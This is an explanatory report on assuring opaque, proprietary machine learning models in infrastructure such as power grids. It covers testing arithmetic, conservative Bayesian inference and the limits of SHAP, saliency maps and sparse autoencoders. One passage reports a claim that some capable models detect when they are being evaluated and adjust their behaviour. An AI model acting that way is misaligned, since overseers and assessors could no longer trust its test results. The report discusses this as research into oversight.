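# Assessing AI in critical infrastructure when models are opaque and vendors keep them secret

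## What must be known about an AI system before infrastructure depends on it?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and banking. Much of it runs on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and turbines. Engineers have automated this control for decades, mostly by writing explicit rules that other people can read. A growing share of the automation now uses machine learning models, which are trained on data instead of being programmed with such rules.

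A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a wind forecast, into an output, such as the likely error in that forecast. Developers choose the function's general form, which has many adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of past examples, called the training data. Most recent progress has come from neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units and can have from a few thousand to many billions of weights.

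Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often present it as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. For a learned model, the argument needs at least four facts: how the model behaves across the conditions of its stated use, where it stops being reliable, what can change after approval, and what happens when an output is wrong.

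These questions already apply to systems in use. About 86% of financial firms in the UK told regulators in a recent survey that they use AI, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*, and roughly half of England's National Health Service trusts have access to AI that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI adoption in US infrastructure is moving faster than the safeguards. But adoption figures don't show how much harm a wrong output could do, which depends largely on where in the operation the model is used.

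### Where AI sits in an operation

Engineers commonly describe an industrial operation with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the physical equipment up to the corporate office. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies used these levels to sort the uses of AI.

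Field devices are at level 0, the bottom level. They include the sensors that measure a process and the actuators that move it, and they mainly supply AI with data. The Californian utility PG&E (2026) collects readings from more than 5.5 million sensors across its grid, and machine learning models scan them for patterns that often precede equipment failure or fire. Trained staff review what the models flag and decide whether to send a crew. An alert in Nevada County led a crew to a transformer with melted insulation. PG&E reports that it intercepted 17 potential ignitions in high-risk areas in 2025, but its announcement does not give the number of false alarms or missed faults. Some of the devices are Gridscope sensors, which are mounted on electric poles. EPRI's *Gridscope*, an entry in a technology directory for utilities, describes the algorithms they rely on as proprietary to the maker.

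Level 1 consists of local controllers, the small industrial computers that each regulate a single process. A few now run learned models. The most direct case comes from a chemical plant in Japan, where the equipment maker Yokogawa (2023) and its customer ENEOS Materials used reinforcement learning to control a distillation column. In this method, an algorithm tries actions, receives a score for each result and shifts towards the actions that score well. Conventional controllers had not worked well enough on the column, so experienced staff had set its valves by hand. The model first ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, then for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. The two companies reported no problems and a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. This is good evidence that the model can handle seasonal changes and routine maintenance on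 one column, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a rare disturbance, which may not occur in a single year.

Levels 2 and 3 cover supervision, first of one process and then of a whole site. Grid control rooms do comparable work over a much larger area. One of their tasks is to set the reserve, which is generating capacity kept ready beyond expected demand in case a power station fails or the wind drops. *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes how MISO, which operates the grid for 45 million people in 15 US states and the Canadian province of Manitoba, already does part of this with machine learning. For the reserve that covers the next half hour to three hours, MISO's staff calculate a normal and a high requirement each season from the uncertainty they observed on past market days. A model then forecasts how uncertain each hour of the following day will be, and the high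 requirement replaces the normal one for every hour the model labels "high". MISO began with the peak-load hour in January 2024 and extended the method to all hours in March 2026.

*Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026), written by three MISO employees, reports that this has made the commitment of power stations more efficient and the grid more reliable. The design also limits the damage a bad forecast can do, because a wrong label only selects the wrong one of two values that people calculated beforehand.

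The top levels, 4 and 5, are the business networks. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that a generative AI tool helps workers at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations. It retrieves documents and controls nothing. Its vendor, Atomic Canyon, has since launched an assistant for the whole US nuclear fleet, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

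CISA and its partners place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, which take in and produce ordinary text, mostly at levels 4 and 5. A predictive model usually has a fixed list of inputs and returns a number or a label, so an engineer can compare each forecast with what later happened. Many predictive models are fairly small. For example, Britain's grid operator, NESO, commissioned reserve-setting models built from gradient boosted trees (Smith Institute, 2022). Each of these models is a long series of small decision trees, in which each tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

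A language model is harder to score. It accepts almost any text, many answers may be acceptable, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different replies. Agents are programs that use a model to choose and carry out steps on their own, and they are beginning to move from office work towards operations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards agents that turn a grid engineer's request into commands for simulation software, run the simulations and summarise the results. An error in such a summary could reach the grid only through the engineer who relies on it, whereas the model at the chemical plant controls the valves directly.

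### A hypothetical grid operator

In a hypothetical case, a grid operator licenses a neural network that recommends every five minutes how much reserve generation to keep running. The operator sends data to the vendor, which hosts the model on its own computers, withholds the weights and training data, and updates the model whenever it likes.

Too little reserve is more dangerous than too much, which wastes fuel and money. If a large power station fails when reserve is short, the operator may have to cut customers off to keep the rest of the grid stable. No real operator described above has accepted terms like these. MISO's model chooses between preset levels, and NESO reports that the British control room insisted that any method for recommending reserve come with an explanation of why the model had suggested that level. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve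 Setting*, a prototype project that ended in March 2024, met this demand with SHAP values, which show how far each input pushed a prediction up or down. Control room engineers received these well, but their approval doesn't settle whether such explanations are a sound basis for trust.

Several parties, including the operator, must assess the hypothetical model from outside because they did not build it. The operator must decide whether to license the model, when its staff should overrule a recommendation, and what they will use if the service disappears. A regulator must decide whether an operator that relies on the model can still meet its duty to keep supply secure, and on what conditions. An auditor must decide only whether the evidence supports the vendor's and operator's claims. An insurer must price the losses, so it needs to know how often they might happen and how many of its customers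 might suffer them on the same day. All four are making predictions, so an explanation of why a past recommendation was reasonable helps them only as far as it helps them predict what will happen later.

The system matters most under stress, meaning in conditions that are rare, extreme or fast-changing, and these are also the conditions with the least data. Suppose a model recommends a reserve level every five minutes, and a severe cold spell lasts three days. The cold spell accounts for 864 of the year's recommendations, or 0.8%. A model that recommended too little reserve every time during the cold spell, but made no other mistake, would still score above 99% for the year.

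As more operators use the same model, the total number of errors rises, and the errors may also coincide. If one recommendation in 100,000 is dangerously low, a single operator should expect about one such error a year, and 20 operators about 21 in total. If the errors were independent, they would mostly fall on different days, and an operator short of power could often buy it from a neighbour. But neighbouring grids share weather as well as vendors, so a storm may well cause identical models to produce the same error everywhere, just when no neighbour has power to spare. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at the same time for a shared reason, such as a common model, vendor or data source. An overnight update from the vendor to all 20 operators could have the same effect in fine weather.

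### Two kinds of opacity

Two kinds of opacity make it hard for an assessor to predict what the reserve model will do. Intrinsic opacity is the difficulty of understanding a learned model even with full access to it. Proprietary opacity is the difficulty that arises when a model's owner withholds its weights, data, design or test results.

The distinction goes back to Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 divided the opacity of algorithms into secrecy, lack of technical literacy, and complexity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates her division, describing secrecy as developers keeping parts of the system, such as the training or test data, inside their organisation, and lack of literacy as a gap in the user's knowledge. Burrell describes complexity as a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human-scale reasoning. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) presents her division alongside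 a later one by Cynthia Rudin, which keeps only complexity and proprietary control.

Leaving out literacy makes sense for infrastructure, since a utility or a regulator can hire people who understand machine learning. But Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that someone competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many weights and connections to work through. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks or months, so a new version can arrive before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. They think large models become practically impossible to understand, though small ones may not.

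Even when a vendor discloses everything about a neural network, it is hard to know why the network gives a certain output for a certain input, or why training gave its weights the values they have. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes much of the second difficulty to features that training shares with complex natural systems, including feedback and sensitive dependence on starting conditions. Knowing why the network produced an output would help a grid operator decide whether to trust its recommendation, and understanding how training shaped the weights would help the operator judge whether next month's version will behave like this month's.

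An AI system can be opaque because its vendor keeps it secret or because the model itself is hard to interpret, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret. When a defendant challenged the tool in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method. It still allowed the tool's use, but required written warnings and barred courts from letting the score determine a sentence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool's reasoning if given access. Disclosure would therefore nearly solve the problem in this case.

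An open-weight model can be opaque without being secret. Anyone can download its weights, but they are a very long list of numbers with no labels. Rost argues that some of the most capable recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. He also hypothesises, from six cases, that disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers. This hypothesis is more relevant to language models and agents than to a network that outputs a quantity of reserve.

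The hypothetical reserve model has both kinds of opacity. If the vendor handed over the weights, the operator could keep a fixed version, run it on its own computers and test it as often as it liked, but its engineers still could not tell from the weights what the model would recommend in a storm. If the vendor instead replaced the network with a one-page formula and kept it secret, the operator, like the Wisconsin court, could not see how the system produced its results.

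## Why can a learned model not be checked like ordinary software?

Engineers gain confidence in conventional safety software from how it was built as well as from tests. They start with a specification of what the software must do for every possible input. They turn the specification into a design, write code for each part, and record which requirement each piece of code meets. Reviewers read the code, and testers choose cases that exercise every part of the design. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls for evidence throughout this process, from the software's safety requirements to tests of the embedded program.

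Suppose the hypothetical grid operator set its reserve with a written rule instead of a neural network. The rule might require enough reserve to replace the largest power station running, plus 10% of the forecast wind output, or 15% when that forecast exceeds 5,000 megawatts. A reviewer can compare the code with the written rule. A tester can concentrate on forecasts just below and just above 5,000 megawatts, because the rule changes only there. If the program is right at 1,000 and 4,999 megawatts, it is very probably right at 3,000, since the same line of code handles all three. If a programmer typed 1.5% instead of 15%, correcting the typo cannot change the reserve for any forecast below the threshold.

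### Where the method breaks down

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why this method fails for most learned models. The first problem is that nobody can write a complete specification, which would have to give the correct reserve for every combination of weather, demand and plant condition. If somebody could, an ordinary program would do the job. The operator can only state a loose aim, such as covering forecast errors without wasting fuel. Developers then collect examples, which become the real specification because they determine what the model does.

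A model's training examples may not reflect what the operator wanted. Grid records show how wrong each past forecast was, but not how much reserve a prudent engineer should have held beforehand. Developers have to work out the reserve from the forecast errors, and any mistake they make goes into the training data. It usually goes into the test data too, because developers commonly split a single data set into training and test parts. Adelard points out that such a test cannot reveal a flaw that both parts share. A model trained toward the wrong goal could therefore still get an excellent score.

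The next difficulty is tracing the design into the finished product. A reviewer can find the 15% in the written rule's code. But training produces weights without any record of which requirement each one serves, and Adelard considers it very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute a particular failure to a particular weight. Reviewers can still examine the program that runs the network, and even prove that it will never crash, but this doesn't check the weights, which determine the recommendations.

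A learned model is also harder to repair. If the reserve model recommends too little during freezing fog, the developers can add examples of freezing fog and retrain it, but this may change its recommendations for every other kind of weather. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the training examples can significantly alter the result. Repairs to ordinary software carry some of the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and thought that only a long period of failure-free running could show that a fix had introduced no new fault. But a conventional team can at least work out which parts of a program a change could affect and retest those, whereas a team that retrains a model probably has to repeat all its tests.

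Finally, tests cover much less than they appear to. A model with 20 inputs, each rounded to just 10 levels, has 10²⁰ possible combinations, and trying a million of them every second would take about three million years. Conventional software can have just as many, so testers rely on boundary cases and assume that nothing surprising happens between them. Adelard argues that testers often cannot find the boundaries in a learned model, and that faults have turned up far from any boundary they would have expected. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by US Department of Defense staff, similarly warns that small changes in an input may produce chaotic changes in the output.

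Learned models differ from ordinary software only in degree. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same complaint about ordinary programs in 1993. A steel beam that has held one load will hold any lighter one, but a program can fail on an input that lies between two it handled correctly. Engineers can, however, read an ordinary program's code to find out where its behaviour changes, and they can do the same with some learned models. Adelard accepts that people can follow a decision tree more easily than a neural network. It exempts the simplest applications from its conclusions, but the reserve network is not one of those applications.

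### How much testing would be enough?

A model's failures follow from its weights and inputs, but nobody can predict which inputs will cause them. Adelard therefore considers it more practical to treat the failures as random, which allows an assessor to estimate how often they occur.

If a model has probability *p* of making a dangerous error in any one case, the probability that it gets through *n* independent cases without such an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this is below 5%, a model with that error rate would rarely get through all *n* cases without a dangerous error, so an assessor who sees none can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound on the error rate after *n* cases with no dangerous errors is therefore about 3/*n*.

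The reserve model makes 288 recommendations a day, or 105,120 a year, which leads to the following figures.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 29 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 285 years |

A target of one dangerous error in 10 million cases is not too strict, since it would allow one operator a dangerous error about every 95 years, and a group of 20 operators one about every five years. But showing that a model meets the target would take one operator 285 years without a dangerous error. If one occurred during the test, the test would have to cover about 47 million cases, or 450 years.

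Two papers established the general result in 1993. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, for which the usual target was a failure probability of about one in a billion over a flight of up to ten hours. They calculated that one copy of a system that only just met this target over ten hours would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

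Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by considering what an observer can infer from a record without failures. If an observer knows nothing else about a program and has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. To justify even odds for a billion hours, they would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours.

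Both papers are about ordinary software, so the arithmetic is not specific to machine learning. Engineers of conventional software have always relied on specifications and reviews to support claims that testing could not, but it is unclear how much reliability this evidence demonstrates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by statistical testing. Returning to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) were astonished that users of this standard still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for following its recommended practices. Adelard's conclusion that AI components cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software is therefore safest read as a statement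 about what engineers can justify. Neural networks come with much less supporting evidence than conventional programs, whose own evidence is imperfect.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/*n* rule requires independent cases, an unchanged model and test cases drawn from real use. The grid example strains all of these assumptions.

Consecutive recommendations are far from independent, because the weather at 10:05 is nearly the same as at 10:00. If the model's errors come in weather episodes that each last three days, a year contains about 120 trials instead of 105,120. A year without errors would then show only that the model fails in fewer than 2.5% of episodes. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly changed what an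 assessor could claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor has little other evidence and cannot rule out dependence, further successes can even reduce the confidence a cautious assessor is entitled to. A long run of successes fits both a reliable model and a slightly worse one whose failures cluster, and the second explanation becomes harder to dismiss as the run grows.

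The hypothetical vendor also updates its model whenever it likes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the usual principle that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. With monthly updates, each version would make about 8,760 recommendations before being replaced. Even if all were sound, that would only rule out error rates above about 1 in 2,900, and a model with that error rate would make 36 dangerous errors a year.

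Results from one setting may not hold in another. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily. A power grid also changes as wind farms open and power stations close. Any period of ordinary operation includes few of the rare conditions that matter most.

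Butler and Finelli identified an exception to the problem of testing time for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The reserve model is such a system. If each test took a tenth of a second, a computer could run 30 million of them in 35 days. But the operator would still need 30 million realistic cases, and ten years of records contain only about a million. A simulator could supply the rest, but the claim would then depend on the simulator's accuracy. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each answer was right.

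Deciding that is difficult for reserve, because a recommendation can be dangerously low and do no harm if no power station happens to fail in those five minutes. The operator would have to work out afterwards, case by case, whether the reserve would have been enough. The records also need to distinguish too little reserve from too much. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem in driverless cars, using a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. When the log didn't show which kind of failure had occurred, the assessor could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to interpret the data cautiously.

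Buying three different models and letting them vote does not remove the need for long testing either. Suppose each model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, a rate that 15 weeks of error-free running could support. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong together only about three times in 100 million cases. Butler and Finelli showed that an assessor cannot rely on that independence. If the models all fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than a single model, and measuring how often they fail together takes as much testing as the vote was supposed to save. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. There is little reason to expect learned models to fail more independently. Adelard notes that developers can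 vary the order or selection of the training data, but the effect is unpredictable, and errors in the data can still affect every version.

### Can other evidence replace some of the testing?

The 3/*n* rule ignores anything assessors knew about the model before the test. They usually know something, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine it with the results. They first state how likely they think each possible failure rate is (the prior), then update those probabilities as results arrive. This is risky when a test produces no failures, because the conclusion then depends heavily on the prior, and few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate.

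Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion". The method then finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with that statement and the test results. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version.

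Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars, asking how many miles a car must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so the 3/*n* rule, which ignores prior evidence, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human would need 69 million miles. An assessor who was 10% confident of this would need 476 million, more than the 3/*n* rule requires.

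The same calculation works for the reserve model. Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence that the error rate is at or below some very good level *ε*, and let *p* be the rate to rule out. In the worst case, a good model is only just as good as *ε*, and a bad one is only just worse than *p*, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. For a clean record and 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is then about

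*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*).

If *p* is 1 in 10 million and *ε* is 1 in a billion, 90% prior confidence reduces the requirement from 30 million cases (285 years) to about 7.5 million (72 years). With 10% prior confidence, it rises to 52 million cases (almost 500 years). At 95% prior confidence, the formula gives zero because the assessor already has the confidence in the claim that the test requires.

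The method can save a great deal of testing, but only if there is good evidence for the prior, which a learned model lacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify in the ordinary way. This could work for a car that has a separate emergency brake, but the confidence would come mainly from the brake. A vendor might instead cite its record with earlier models. If an assessor knew only that ten models from the same process had all met the target, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini would give the eleventh a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of meeting it too. But confirming that the first ten had met a target of 1 in 10 million would require observing each of them for centuries.

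An update also weakens the evidence gathered before it. In the driverless-car example, Zhao and colleagues supposed that the old version had completed its 69 million miles and that the assessor was 99% sure the new one was no worse. The new version would still need about 19 million more miles. If the assessor were only 80% sure, it would need about 170 million.

### Does every use need such high reliability?

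A lower reliability target is often more practical. Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without an error, and Zhao and colleagues found that strong prior evidence could reduce the number of cases to below 1,000. They were considering vehicles in restricted places such as farms and factories. Many infrastructure uses are no more demanding. When PG&E's models flag a healthy transformer, for instance, the company wastes a crew's time.

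An operator can also arrange the wider system so that it relies less on the model. MISO's two preset reserve levels do this. Britain's nuclear industry has long applied a similar principle. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that its guidelines never allowed anyone to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed. Designers had to get any further safety from separate equipment. People later cited the paper as proof that 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 was a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011, because what an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

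This reply works wherever a wrong output does little harm or something else reliably catches it. It doesn't help the hypothetical operator, whose reserve comes straight from the model's recommendation, unless the operator changes that arrangement. It also doesn't justify lowering a target just because it is hard to show that the original has been met. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a target 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B some 20 years earlier.

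### Are human operators any easier to check?

Control rooms already depend on people, whose brains nobody can inspect and who have never passed 30 million test cases. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this point, writing that where people are known to make frequent mistakes, as in some surgery that robots could perform, even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so Adelard allows that a model of uncertain reliability may be justified if it removes more risk than it adds, for example by sparing a worker exposure to radiation. Adelard also suggests using a model as a second check on an operator's decisions, with the operator deciding whenever the two disagree.

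The comparison shows that opacity alone is not a reason to reject a model. It also replaces an almost unreachable target with one an operator might be able to test. If experienced staff set the reserve dangerously low once in 10,000 decisions, 30,000 test cases without such an error would be fair evidence that the model does no worse, given the same assumptions as before. The operator would first have to measure the human error rate under comparable conditions.

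A model and human staff could have the same average error rate but pose different risks. Adelard thinks a model is unlikely to outperform the existing method on every input, so a model with fewer errors overall might still fail in situations that staff handle well. It also warns that one fault could make many identical AI systems fail together. Control rooms with different staff are less likely to fail together. A fair comparison would therefore have to count both how often each control room fails and how often several fail at once.

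## Can explanations and interpretability tools show how a model will behave?

Testing the reserve model thoroughly enough to support a strong claim could take centuries, so assessors have good reason to examine how it reaches its recommendations. If engineers could see that it had learned a sensible rule, they might predict what it would do in a storm without waiting for one. Some tools score each input's influence on a single output, and others examine the activity inside the network. Language models can also describe their reasoning in words. An assessor needs to know whether these scores, examinations or descriptions predict behaviour on untested inputs.

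### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to one output. SHAP, the method in NESO's prototype, takes its scores from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in a set *S* have today's values and the others vary as they did in past data. With *n* features, the score of feature *i* is

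*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature *i* joins the set. The first bracket weights these changes so that the score is their average over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose the reserve model has only two inputs, wind and temperature, and recommends 1,000 megawatts on average. Knowing only that today is windy raises the average to 1,300, and knowing only that it is cold raises it to 1,100. Today is both windy and cold, and the model recommends 1,800. Wind adds 300 if it comes first and 700 if it comes second, so its score is the average of the two, 500. Cold adds 100 or 500, so its score is 300. The two scores add up to 800, the difference between today's recommendation and the model's average.

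On an equally windy day with ordinary temperatures, the model would recommend 500 megawatts less on average, 1,300 instead of 1,800. An operator might wrongly take the score for cold to mean that it would recommend only 300 less.

Scores can mislead even when there is only one input. The score is then just today's output minus the average output, and two very different models can share it:

| Wind forecast (MW) | Reserve from model A (MW) | Reserve from model B (MW) |
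|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 | 700 |

If the three forecasts are equally common, both models recommend an average of 1,000 megawatts of reserve. When the forecast is 2,000, both recommend 1,100, so wind scores +100 in each. But if the forecast then rises to 3,000, model A adds 100 megawatts of reserve and model B cuts 400. The operator cannot tell from the score which model it has.

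Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference from the average, and linear, meaning that a feature which doesn't interact with others gets the score it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does another popular method, Integrated Gradients. Suppose an assessor uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as the wind forecast increases slightly. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

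specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the probabilities of recognising each kind of model correctly. Tossing a coin does just as well. The proof assumes a type of model flexible enough to bend sharply outside the region of interest, as even modest neural networks are. NESO's boosted trees produce steps instead of continuous lines, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them, but a decision tree could reproduce either model in the table exactly.

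A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores showed if the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether they showed if raising or lowering that feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as measuring how the output responds to a tiny change, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but failed on other datasets, and a user could not have known in advance where they would work. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a proof that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, as temperature, wind and demand are, although scoring related features as a group can work.

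Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach of running the model on many nearby inputs and seeing how the output changes. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would give a better than 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. At a tenth of a second per run, the check would take about half an hour. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. At the same rate of growth, a model with 20 features would need roughly 200 million runs, or more than seven months, to do this check for a single forecast.

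Control room staff can still use SHAP values to see how today's recommendation differs from the average, and an odd value may help them spot a faulty input. But SHAP values don't show what the model will recommend if the wind picks up.

In hospitals, attribution often takes the form of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the model's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network has learned. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced almost the same maps, so their maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. The maps that failed still looked convincing, partly because they resembled the output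 of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these checks depend on the images used, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. Passing also shows only that a saliency map depends on the model, not that it predicts the model's next mistake.

### Looking inside the network

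Someone with access to the weights can record a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. Reading them one at a time reveals little, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that each concept has its own combination of units, called a direction, which lets a network represent many more concepts than it has units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites the list of activations **x** as a weighted sum,

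**x** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where each **d** is a learned direction, also called a feature, and most of the weights *z* are zero for any one input. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of too many features at once. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature and try to give it a name, such as "legal terminology".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that fully trained autoencoders reproduced about 85% of the variation in a language model's activations. That figure measures how well the autoencoders copied the activations, and an autoencoder can copy well without finding the right features. The researchers showed this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71% of the variation, but three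 found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%.

Almost all the features the autoencoders found in the artificial data were among the most common ones. If real networks behave like that data, an autoencoder would probably miss a feature that becomes active only in freezing fog, which is a serious weakness for an assessor concerned with how a model behaves under stress.

Korznikov and colleagues then fixed parts of their autoencoders at or near random values and tried them on real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for how understandable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model uses. These results don't show that autoencoders learn nothing, since the remaining parts could still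 learn and make up for the random ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a random projection scored well below a trained autoencoder on all six benchmarks, although it reached about 0.74 on two of them.

Circuit tracing tries to show how features combine to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces some of a language model's components with more readable approximations and then draws a graph for one prompt. The nodes are the parts of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. Each link has a weight, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines as the activity of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. An engineer can use the graph to form a theory about why the model gave a strange answer. However, each prompt needs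 its own graph, and every graph describes the replacement model, which may differ from the original in the case the engineer cares about.

Two papers from 2025 tested prediction more directly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge strings of brackets. A model could fit all the training examples by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. Every model scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, but the models gave different answers on strings whose brackets were equal in number but not properly nested.

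Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs different parts of its input. In one study, models whose attention tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones as well. A network's internals can therefore contain information about its future behaviour that its test score does not.

The same paper shows how easily an engineer could misread that information. Disabling some of the attention patterns that predicted the nesting rule made the models follow it more closely, so those patterns had been interfering with the rule. Disabling all the attention patterns together lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A few models judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

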